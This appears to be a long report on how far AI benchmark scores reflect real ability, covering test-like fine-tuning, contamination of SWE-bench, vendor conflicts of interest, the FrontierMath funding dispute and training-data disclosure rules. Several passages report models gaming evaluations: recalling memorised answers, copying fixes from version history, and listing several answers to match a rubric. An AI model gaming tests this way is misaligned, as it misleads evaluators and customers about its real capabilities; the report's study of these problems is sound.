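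The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 problems could teach a model a good deal of mathematics. The older models may have caught up by learning something they lacked. Either way, fine-tuning reproduced the newer models' advantage with very little compute compared with pretraining.

Training on examples that resemble the test also changes how abrupt progress appears. Small models often score no better than chance on MMLU, and scores begin to climb only above a certain size. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, their scores began to climb at about a twentieth of the pretraining compute needed before. A jump in a benchmark score may therefore come from a change in the training data, even if the underlying ability has been growing steadily.

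### What later studies added

Equal preparation also makes different benchmarks agree more. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two benchmarks rank the models, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76 per cent of the time on average before fine-tuning and 88 per cent after.

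A single underlying factor, which rose with pretraining compute, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in scores before preparation and 86 per cent after. Much of what made one model look strong in mathematics and another in medicine therefore came from what each had already been trained on, as we would expect if data choices shape the pattern of abilities. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for leading models doing long professional tasks.

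Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect in models trained to reason. The reported scores of several fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math averaged 27 points above the base model's. Wang and Heckel first trained each model on one question with its answer to teach it the format. They then used RL on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. After this training, the fine-tuned models' average lead nearly vanished.

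But one fine-tuned model, which had learned from the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. Its training seems to have added something that brief practice could not. That practice was itself a form of RL on mathematics, so it may have done more than make the base model familiar with the questions. The other gains seem to have been easy to reproduce, but they may still have involved reasoning ability.

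A model can also score below its ability because a test is unfamiliar. On a test of clinical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel's base models scored poorly at first but were about as accurate as human doctors after preparation. A hospital that saw only the first scores might have rejected a model that needed very little training.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on close variants of benchmark questions also improves performance on other questions. They trained Olmo 3 on variants of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66 per cent to about 86 to 88 per cent, and it did just as well on the half for which it had seen no variants. On TrueDetective, a related test, its score stayed at about 28 per cent. They call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extended to new questions from the same benchmark but not to the related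 one. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, so a real improvement might not have shown up in its score. In programming, training on variants of MBPP did raise the score on a different benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent.

A small share of variants was enough to produce the effect. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were variants of any given MBPP question. When they added MuSR variants at that rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen questions than the same models trained without them. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the score of the version trained without the variants fell. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as a debunking of AI, since much of the improvement in a score can still be general even when some of it is shallow.

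One objection to asking this question is that if a developer trains a model on every common kind of task, the customer may not care whether it could handle an unfamiliar one. This is a good argument for routine work, but it is less reassuring to a company that wants a model to deal with an unusual contract or a new type of fraud.

Leaderboards give developers a reason to keep practising for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* models them as a game in which each developer can spend money to raise its score on a particular benchmark. Under the usual rules the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one of them would gain by changing its own choice. For example, if two equally good models are tied, either developer can take first place with a little more practice, and the other then has a reason to respond. The paper proves that, under mild conditions,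 giving all models the same preparation before the test produces a single equilibrium in which they rank by their underlying quality.

A leaderboard that combines many tests may still be open to manipulation. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, and calculates the smallest number of tests a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. That number would be useful to publish next to a ranking.

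### When a ten-point lead shrinks to two

Suppose model A scores 70 per cent on a test of contract questions and model B scores 60. An evaluator then gives both models the same practice set and tests them again. A now scores 80 and B scores 78, so A's lead has fallen from ten points to two.

The ten-point lead is the right comparison for a small law firm that plans to use a model without modifying it, on questions much like those on the test. The firm will benefit from A's extra preparation, and it doesn't matter whether that preparation taught law or exam technique as long as the answers are right.

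An insurer that plans to train a model on its own 20,000 past contracts should look at the two-point lead, because it will be giving the model practice anyway. If B costs half as much to run, a two-point lead may not justify the extra cost of the other model. The lead may also be due to chance, which could easily produce a two-point gap on a test of 400 questions but would seldom produce a ten-point one.

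Suppose a third buyer wants help with negotiations, which the test doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking after preparation is the better guide, because such rankings are more consistent across benchmarks. But neither figure measures negotiation, so the buyer would learn more by trying both models on a few old cases.

The missing eight points may reflect knowledge of the law rather than exam technique. If the practice set taught B when a tenant loses the right to end a lease, B knew less law at the start. The shrinking lead shows that some shared practice could make up most of the difference, but it doesn't show what the practice taught.

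### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. It became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

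The 59.4 per cent that Rajan cites is the share of tasks found faulty in OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Many tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the problem, so repairs that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the problem didn't specify. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark at 5 to 10 per cent. OpenAI's audit implies a share of at least 16 per cent (82 of 500), not counting any faults in the problems it didn't examine.

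A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 six months earlier, so a model that had not seen the answers in training had little room left to improve.

Contamination gave models a way to pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points by themselves. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the program's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some original problems or repairs from memory. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

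OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflected real improvement in software development. That conclusion is reasonable, but it applies only to the last few points. OpenAI itself says that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first.

Even a sound test may leave out much of what programmers want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether the people who maintain the programs would accept the repairs that passed the tests. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the contributions that passed. At that rate, a model that scored 60 per cent would produce an acceptable repair for about 30 per cent of problems.

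METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on what the models can do. A human programmer would get comments and try again, but these models had only one chance. They also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may well be higher for current models. The study is still good evidence that passing the tests and writing code a project would accept are different abilities.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it showed fewer signs of contamination. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the programs' version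 history.

### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Scores have also risen quickly on two benchmarks that were extremely hard when they appeared. One of them, Humanity's Last Exam, tests reasoning across many academic disciplines. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 per cent when they introduced it in January 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent using software tools.

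When Epoch AI launched the Tier 4 problems of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent on them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can no longer separate the best models, because a better model has almost no room to score higher.

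An outsider can't tell from the two scores alone how much each cause contributed to the gain. AI companies used more computing power, did far more RL and bought many difficult questions from people with doctorates. Some of those questions probably resembled the ones in these benchmarks, since vendors ask for short, checkable problems that current models get wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools may also account for part of the difference.

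OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows that the gain in mathematics is real. It is still uncertain how much of that gain depended on practice in mathematics. If most of it did, progress should be slower in fields where companies buy less practice. If it came mainly from larger models and better training methods, other fields should improve too. The rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam fits either explanation, because the exam covers many disciplines but its questions all take a similar form.

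### Better tests and what they cost

Private questions are the most direct protection against copying. OpenAI recommends them and cites GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the answers. They are expensive, though. Mercor spent at least $2,500 per task on its first professional benchmark, and at that rate 500 tasks would cost at least $1.25 million. Mistakes are also harder to find in a private test than in a public one like SWE-bench Verified, whose problems anyone could inspect. And keeping the questions private doesn't stop AI companies from training on the same kind of task. A company that knows the test covers investment banking can buy a thousand banking tasks without seeing any of the test questions.

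New questions protect against copying only while they are new. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that change continuously or draw questions at random from a growing pool. Someone has to keep paying for new questions, and a rise from 60 per cent in June to 65 in December may only mean that December's questions were easier. Models trained on a question format also still have an advantage when new questions use it. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a second test from the same field alongside the main one. This is cheap, and a gain on only one of the two is a warning that the model may have improved only at that test, provided the other isn't too hard for the model to show any progress.

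Equal preparation deals with practice directly, and a public leaderboard called LM-Harmony already uses it. But evaluators must train every model they compare, which some companies that sell access to their models make difficult. They also need suitable practice data, which many benchmarks no longer provide. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on the same mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on where the examples came from. Their alternative method needs only one answered question, and its results varied by less than a point, but it still requires access to the model's internal numbers.

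Expert training data makes equal preparation even harder. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator may struggle to correct for training on proprietary tasks. If one company has bought 5,000 private tax tasks, the evaluator can't give them to competitors, and a substitute set may be worse. If it is, some of the company's lead would remain after this preparation and look like a difference in underlying quality.

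Trials on real work come closest to what a customer wants to know, and they can reveal faults that no one thought to include in a rubric. But they are slow and need skilled judges, who don't always agree. They also need to be large to detect small differences between models. If reviewers accept 50 per cent of one model's work and 55 per cent of another's, they would need to review about 1,600 pieces from each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour per review and $110 an hour, the reviewers' pay alone would be about $176,000.

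## Can companies that sell training data also run fair tests?

Several well-known tests of professional work come from vendors, which already employ people who can write hard questions and check the answers. These vendors also sell training data to the AI companies whose models they rank. A vendor might therefore be tempted to favour a customer, or to design a test that makes its own data look valuable.

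Selling training data is a much larger business than selling tests. An employee of a start-up that builds environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. This is one person's estimate of requests, not spending. Foody's talk for Sequoia Capital also suggests a large difference. He said some leading AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, whose APEX-Agents benchmark had 480 tasks.

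### Who makes the tests

Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 experts competed for prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. People reviewed only the questions that several leading models got wrong, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions. Scale recruited the reviewers through Outlier, its platform for paid data work, so its own workers helped decide which of the outsiders' questions the exam would include.

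Scale also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which began in 2024 with coding, mathematics, instruction following and languages. *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025) describes how Scale added 15 benchmarks in 2025 and now gives awards to the best models. Mercor's first benchmark, APEX, covers banking, consulting, law and medicine. Mercor later added APEX-Agents and APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark.

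| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions | Who paid | Public | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 outside experts | The organisers, through $500,000 in prizes | 2,500 questions | A private set |
| SEAL leaderboards, as launched | Experts chosen by Scale | Scale | Methods and rankings | The prompts |
| APEX, extended version | 137 experts recruited by Mercor | Mercor | 100 cases | 400 cases |
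| APEX-Agents, original version | 256 experts recruited by Mercor | Mercor | All 480 tasks, with rubrics and answers | Nothing |

In Surge's writing test, Hemingway Bench, professional writers compare two models' work without knowing which model wrote which piece. Nick Heiner of Surge described the test in a conference talk, summarised in AI Engineer's *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026).

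### From a low score to a sale

The conflict can develop without anyone cheating. A vendor publishes a test that leading models do badly on. An AI company that wants a better score needs to train its model on similar tasks, and the vendor already has the experts, software and rubric format to supply them. The company buys the tasks, its next model scores higher, and the vendor cites the improvement as proof that its data works. But training on similar tasks can raise a model's score more than its general ability, so the vendor may be overstating how much its data improved the model.

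Sean Cai, who writes about data markets, thinks vendors commonly build benchmarks that help them sell data. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), he said that vendors have experts write tasks with a chatbot's help, keep the tasks where the model's answer differs from the expert's, and call the result a hard benchmark. He said they then sell data for improving scores on it. He called this "Goodhart's law with a profit motive", after the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Cai named no vendor that had done all of this, and he ended the talk by announcing his own data business.

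Mercor's publications document most of the sequence. The company released the APEX-Agents benchmark in January 2026. That month, *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reported that training on 874 Mercor tasks had nearly doubled an open model's score on the benchmark, from 3.8 per cent. In February, the GLM 4.7 model that Foody later described to Sequoia Capital took first place in corporate law. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) stated that this kind of training "validates the quality of our data".

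By September the tasks had become an "off-the-shelf" dataset, the kind that Mercor sells to several customers. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes 1,928 tasks that have "the same shape as the public benchmark" but use none of its prompts or simulated offices. Training on them raised an open Qwen model's score from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. Foody also told the Sequoia Capital audience that Mercor can base its price per task on how much the customer values leading a particular leaderboard.

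The evidence doesn't include a named AI company that did badly on APEX-Agents, bought this data and then did better. Applied Compute trained the models in January and February as Mercor's partner in the experiment. For Scale AI, the evidence shows only that the company offers this kind of help. Its *Advancing Frontier Model Evaluation* (2025) advertises a service that finds patterns in a model's mistakes and helps to fix them, for example by "retraining on targeted data", which Scale also sells.

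This report documents no case of a vendor rigging a test for a customer. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) warned that a vendor could choose questions that suit a client's model, but said they did not see this effect in the SEAL rankings.

### Bias without bad intent

Bansal and Maini also tested whether a vendor's experts might prefer answers that resemble their own, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for two vendors' experts. Each stand-in answered the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both stand-ins then judged the two copies on 805 new prompts. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51 per cent of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39 per cent of the time. The choice of judge changed the result by 12 percentage points, even though no test questions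 had leaked.

Human experts probably have more varied tastes than a single model, so the effect may be smaller among people. It should also matter less for a share price, which is either right or wrong, than for an essay. But some vendor rankings do depend on taste. Scale's contributors vote on the models in SEAL Showdown, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). If these voters also write training data, a model trained on their work has the advantage of matching their tastes, which other users may not share.

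Mercor has some evidence that its data improves a model's performance beyond Mercor's own test. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) reports how the February model did on benchmarks from other organisations. On OpenAI's GDPval, judges rated 62.7 per cent of its work at least as good as a professional's, up from 55.0 per cent. It gained 8 points on Toolathlon, a test of using many software tools. It also improved at medical questions on the original APEX, although its new training covered only law, consulting and finance. Robinson works for Mercor, and the GDPval result comes from a single run, but a customer should still give these results more weight than a higher place on Mercor's own leaderboard.

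### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

The best-known dispute over a benchmark's independence involved FrontierMath, which was created by Epoch AI, a research group rather than a data vendor. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside for independent tests.

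Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its sponsor. It had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the funding, but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model that December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with 2 per cent for the best earlier model. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them.

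More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems. A post on the forum LessWrong by an Epoch AI contractor (Fortune, 2025) said that they did not know about OpenAI's role and that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work (The Decoder). Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he said that the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch AI should have "negotiated harder" for openness. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it could at least have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

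The set of 50 was also unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on those problems. A set that small can expose a large deception but not a modest one, because if a model solves a quarter of 50 problems, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 12 percentage points in either direction.

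None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But access could have helped it in other ways, such as by showing which branches of mathematics to train its models on. Competitors couldn't get the same access, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to make both public. It later wrote harder problems for OpenAI.

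### Why vendors make tests anyway

If vendors stopped making benchmarks, fewer good ones would exist. Vendors have already found and screened experts who can write questions that current models fail. Writing a good test is also expensive. Heiner's hypothetical coding test has 1,000 tasks, each taking an engineer 60 hours. At $250 an hour, the test costs $15 million, plus $5 million a year to replace a third of the tasks. That is $15,000 per task, six times what Mercor reported spending on the first APEX, and Heiner's employer sells expensive human work. But most university departments would struggle to afford a test even at Mercor's price.

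Vendors also have a reputation to protect. Meta has only a minority stake in Scale, without voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Scale now ranks the models of one of its owners. OpenAI soon joined Google in pulling away from Scale, according to Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, so a vendor that seems too close to one customer can evidently lose others quickly.

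However, Google reportedly worried about its secrets, not its place in a ranking. Reputation also does less to stop a vendor from publishing a test that exaggerates the value of its data, because every customer that buys the data can advertise a higher score. AI companies can protect themselves by comparing models trained with and without the data. The test is most likely to mislead outsiders, such as a law firm that uses the leaderboard to choose a model.

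### Which safeguards would work?

Bansal and Maini suggest borrowing a rule from finance, where firms have to separate divisions whose interests conflict. Mercor doesn't appear to separate its benchmark work from the promotion of its data. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson co-wrote the APEX-Agents paper and also wrote the January article promoting the training tasks. Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that Mercor has "siloed" teams for important customers, but those protect one customer's data from another. To separate testing from sales, a vendor would need different managers and preferably different experts, because a lawyer who writes a sealed question in March could write a very similar training task in June without meaning to copy it.

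Keeping test questions secret stops AI companies from studying them beforehand, but the vendor can still see them. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers, which may record them. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) addresses this with a strict rule that a model normally qualifies only if its developer has never had a model tested on those prompts. Scale greys out any exceptions.

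Comparing a model's scores on public and sealed questions can help show whether its developer trained on the public ones. Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Productivity Index*, gave ten models both sets of APEX cases, and nine did better on the sealed set. A much better score on the public cases by a later model would suggest that its developer had trained on them. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for the same purpose, but Scale Labs doesn't report scores on it. In September 2026 some of the private questions went into HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the exam, leaving fewer for the check.

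Outside audits would check the vendor's judgement, which can change a ranking even when nobody leaks a question. In July 2026 Mercor discovered that some models were listing several possible answers to raise the chance that one would match the rubric. Mercor removed or withheld those models' scores, revised the tasks and replaced the grader, and the rankings shifted (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*). The changes seem sensible, since a banker has to choose one figure. But Mercor's own experts did the auditing, and Mercor, which says on its website that the top five AI labs use it, decided whose scores to take down.

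Scale said in 2024 that it planned to have trusted organisations review its leaderboards, but did not name any. Scale and the Center for AI Safety later paid outsiders to find errors in Humanity's Last Exam, although Scale disqualified anyone who posted the errors publicly. Mercor has published its revised tasks and evaluation software, so competitors can look for faults too. Heiner, for example, said that some APEX files contradicted the answers in the rubric. He has a commercial reason to criticise Mercor, but others can check whether he is right.

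Disclosing funding is the easiest safeguard. Bansal and Maini propose a "Financial Incentive Statement" in which an evaluator declares its conflicts of interest. To be useful, a data vendor's statement would list which of the ranked companies buy its data, how much they spend and whether any of them has seen the test questions. Disclosure wouldn't remove the conflict, but it would have let FrontierMath's contributors consider the funding when deciding whether to take part.

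Tests paid for by governments or foundations would weaken the commercial incentive more directly. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry, biology, computer security and the ability to work autonomously. The foundation Open Philanthropy has invited proposals for better tests of abilities that could contribute to catastrophe. These priorities leave most tests of ordinary legal or financial work to companies with something to sell. Money isn't the main obstacle, since Heiner's $15 million is at most 0.3 per cent of what AI companies probably spend on human data in a year.

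A public body would still need experts, and might hire a vendor to find them. The American standards agency, NIST, has developed benchmarks with Scale. To keep such a test independent, the public body could own the questions, have a second organisation choose which ones to use, and bar the vendor from selling training data in that field while the test is in use. A vendor would probably charge more to accept the last condition, because the training data is worth more to it than the test.

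## What must AI companies disclose about their training data and its cost?

An AI company may have to disclose which websites it copied, what computing it has ordered and which dangers it tested its models for. None of the main disclosure rules in Europe or the United States requires it to disclose how much it spends on expert data, or in which fields. Legislators and regulators wrote those rules for investors, copyright holders and people worried about their privacy or about catastrophic accidents, and the rules cover expert data only incidentally.

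### Anthropic's share-sale filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish its accounts and the main risks to its business. Anthropic filed a preliminary version of this disclosure, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, with a notice on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The document has 335 pages, 94 of them about risks, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026).

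*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives three large operating costs for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue of $16.29 billion and operating loss of $693 million imply total operating costs of $16.98 billion, and subtracting the three costs from that total gives the remainder.

| Operating cost, first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion |
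| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion |
| Personnel | $3.15 billion |
| Everything else | about $1.7 billion |

Neither Franzen nor EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) mentions a cost line for training data or a warning about data vendors. Both are summaries, so the full accounts may still list data as a separate cost.

If Anthropic spends $1 billion a year on human data, roughly what Handshake estimates for a leading AI company, half a year's data would cost $500 million. That would be nearly 30 per cent of "everything else" but only 3 per cent of all operating costs. If Anthropic counted it under computing and infrastructure instead, it would be less than 6 per cent of that line, and an outsider could not separate it from the rest.

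The filing gives far more detail about computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment of 2 November put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, and that "substantially all" of this was for computing and infrastructure. Google's cloud alone accounted for $121.3 billion, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier. Anthropic also reports its quarterly spending on computing, which was $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra.

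The phrase "substantially all" doesn't show that data purchases are trivial. One per cent of $895.4 billion is about $9 billion, or nine years of data at Handshake's estimate. But data contracts often run for a quarter at a time, so most future purchases probably wouldn't count as commitments.

American securities law explains much of this difference. Companies have to disclose what is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. They can usually keep ordinary supply contracts private unless the business depends substantially on them. Anthropic can't run without Google's chips, but it can replace a data vendor, and Kourabi and Patel believe it buys environments from more than a dozen vendors. Starting with their 2027 accounts, listed companies will have to follow a new American accounting standard that breaks down expenses further, into categories such as employee pay and depreciation.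 Payments to a data vendor would normally fall outside those categories.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through a leak. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's costs for the year at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, so here too the supplier that outsiders can identify sells computing.

A vendor's accounts might reveal more than a buyer's. Listed American companies have to report the revenue from each customer that accounts for at least 10 per cent of the total, although they don't have to name the customer. If Mercor listed its shares, investors would probably learn how much each of its largest customers paid, but they wouldn't learn whether the money paid for training data in law or chemistry.

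### Europe's public summary and private form

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can enforce this requirement from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

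The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, so it applies to expert data. Developers have to list the main public datasets and name the most heavily scraped websites, generally the top 10 per cent by amount of content. They also have to state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. For other private datasets obtained from third parties, they can give a general description unless the dataset is already publicly known. A developer that scraped enough articles from a newspaper's website therefore has to name the site, but it usually doesn't have to name a vendor that sold it legal tasks.

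The template also reports size in ranges too broad to reveal purchases of expert data. For text, a developer chooses one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Suppose a company buys 5,000 tax tasks at $1,650 each, and each contains 2,000 tokens of text. It has spent $8.25 million on 10 million tokens, one millionth of 10 trillion. Buying ten times as many tasks would almost certainly leave the company in the same range.

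European regulators can request more information than the public sees. The AI Act requires most developers to keep technical documentation, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 includes a standard form for it. Developers use the form to describe how they obtained and selected their data, including the methods and resources they used to annotate it, and to give the number of data points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

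The request for annotation "resources" comes closest of all these rules to covering expert labour. A developer answering in full could name the vendors, the professions and the number of people. But the form doesn't require spending or a breakdown by profession, so a developer might answer with a sentence about specialist contractors. By contrast, developers have to give the number of computing operations used in training. The European AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation, but they have to protect trade secrets, so the answers may never become public.

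### California and New York

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so developers can't leave out expert data merely because they used it after pretraining.

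The summary has to cover twelve points. The most relevant here are the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, the number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. The developer can give the number of data points as a general range, and can say simply that it bought or licensed data, without disclosing whether it spent $20,000 or $200 million.

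Asking who owns the data may reveal little about vendors, because an AI company that buys a set of tasks outright becomes their owner. Asking for the source is more promising, but a company might be able to answer "specialist data suppliers" in a high-level summary. Developers are most likely to mention professional fields when they explain how the data serves the system's purpose. Even then, a company that disclosed using legal and medical tasks wouldn't have to say which it bought more of.

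xAI sued to stop the law at the end of December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. xAI evidently considers even a short description of its datasets valuable to competitors.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on the same day as AB 2013 but focuses on safety risks. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

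New York's counterpart to California's SB 53, the RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators later amended it to follow California's approach closely. Neither law requires developers to report what data they bought. A company that commissioned 10,000 virology tasks would have to summarise its assessment of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it could keep the order secret. SB 53 counts the computing used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so legislators recognised that post-training adds to a model's abilities, but they chose to measure it only in computing.

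### Why copyright and privacy rules miss spending

The European summary and AB 2013 focus on where training material came from and what rights other people have in it. This helps copyright holders who want to know whether a developer copied their books, and patients who want to know whether it used their medical records.

Expert data is made to order, so it usually raises neither copyright nor data-protection problems. A lawyer who writes a task about an office lease, for example, signs over her rights and invents the tenant. A company with careful contracts therefore has little to report to a copyright holder or a data-protection regulator, however much it paid for the data. Scraped web pages cost the developer almost nothing, but they take up much more space in the disclosures because they belong to other people.

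These rules also measure data by volume, which is a poor guide to cost. A novel and a set of rubrics might contain the same number of tokens, even though the developer copied the novel from the internet and paid specialists tens of thousands of dollars for the rubrics. An outsider would need the number of tasks in each field and the price of each task to work out spending by field, and none of these rules requires developers to disclose either.

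### What model reports contain

Developers usually publish a technical report or safety document with a new model, and these used to contain more about human labour. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI described a team of about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. The paper included OpenAI's screening process, parts of the contractors' instructions and the results of a demographic survey of them. In its GPT-4 report a year later, OpenAI withheld how it had built the dataset, what hardware it had used and how much computing the model had required, citing competition and safety.

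OpenAI's August 2025 document for GPT-5 briefly mentions that the training data included information from users and from "human trainers and researchers". Anthropic's May 2025 document for Claude Opus 4 lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data. This confirms that Anthropic bought human data, but the document doesn't specify how much, from whom or in which fields. Anthropic's later document for Claude Opus 5 is no more specific about professions or money.

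Developers of models that anyone can download tend to reveal more, particularly about computing. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek gave this breakdown for its R1 model, assuming a processor costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Stage | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by RL | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
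| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $10,000 for creating R1's data covers only the cost of running processors. DeepSeek also used human annotators to tidy up some of the reasoning traces, but the table doesn't include their pay. The total also excludes the cost of the base model.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) comes much closer to a breakdown by field. Meta published both the computing used for its largest model, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the mix of its human preference data. General English made up 81.99 per cent of the comparisons, coding 6.93 per cent, reasoning and tools 5.89 per cent, and other languages 5.19 per cent.

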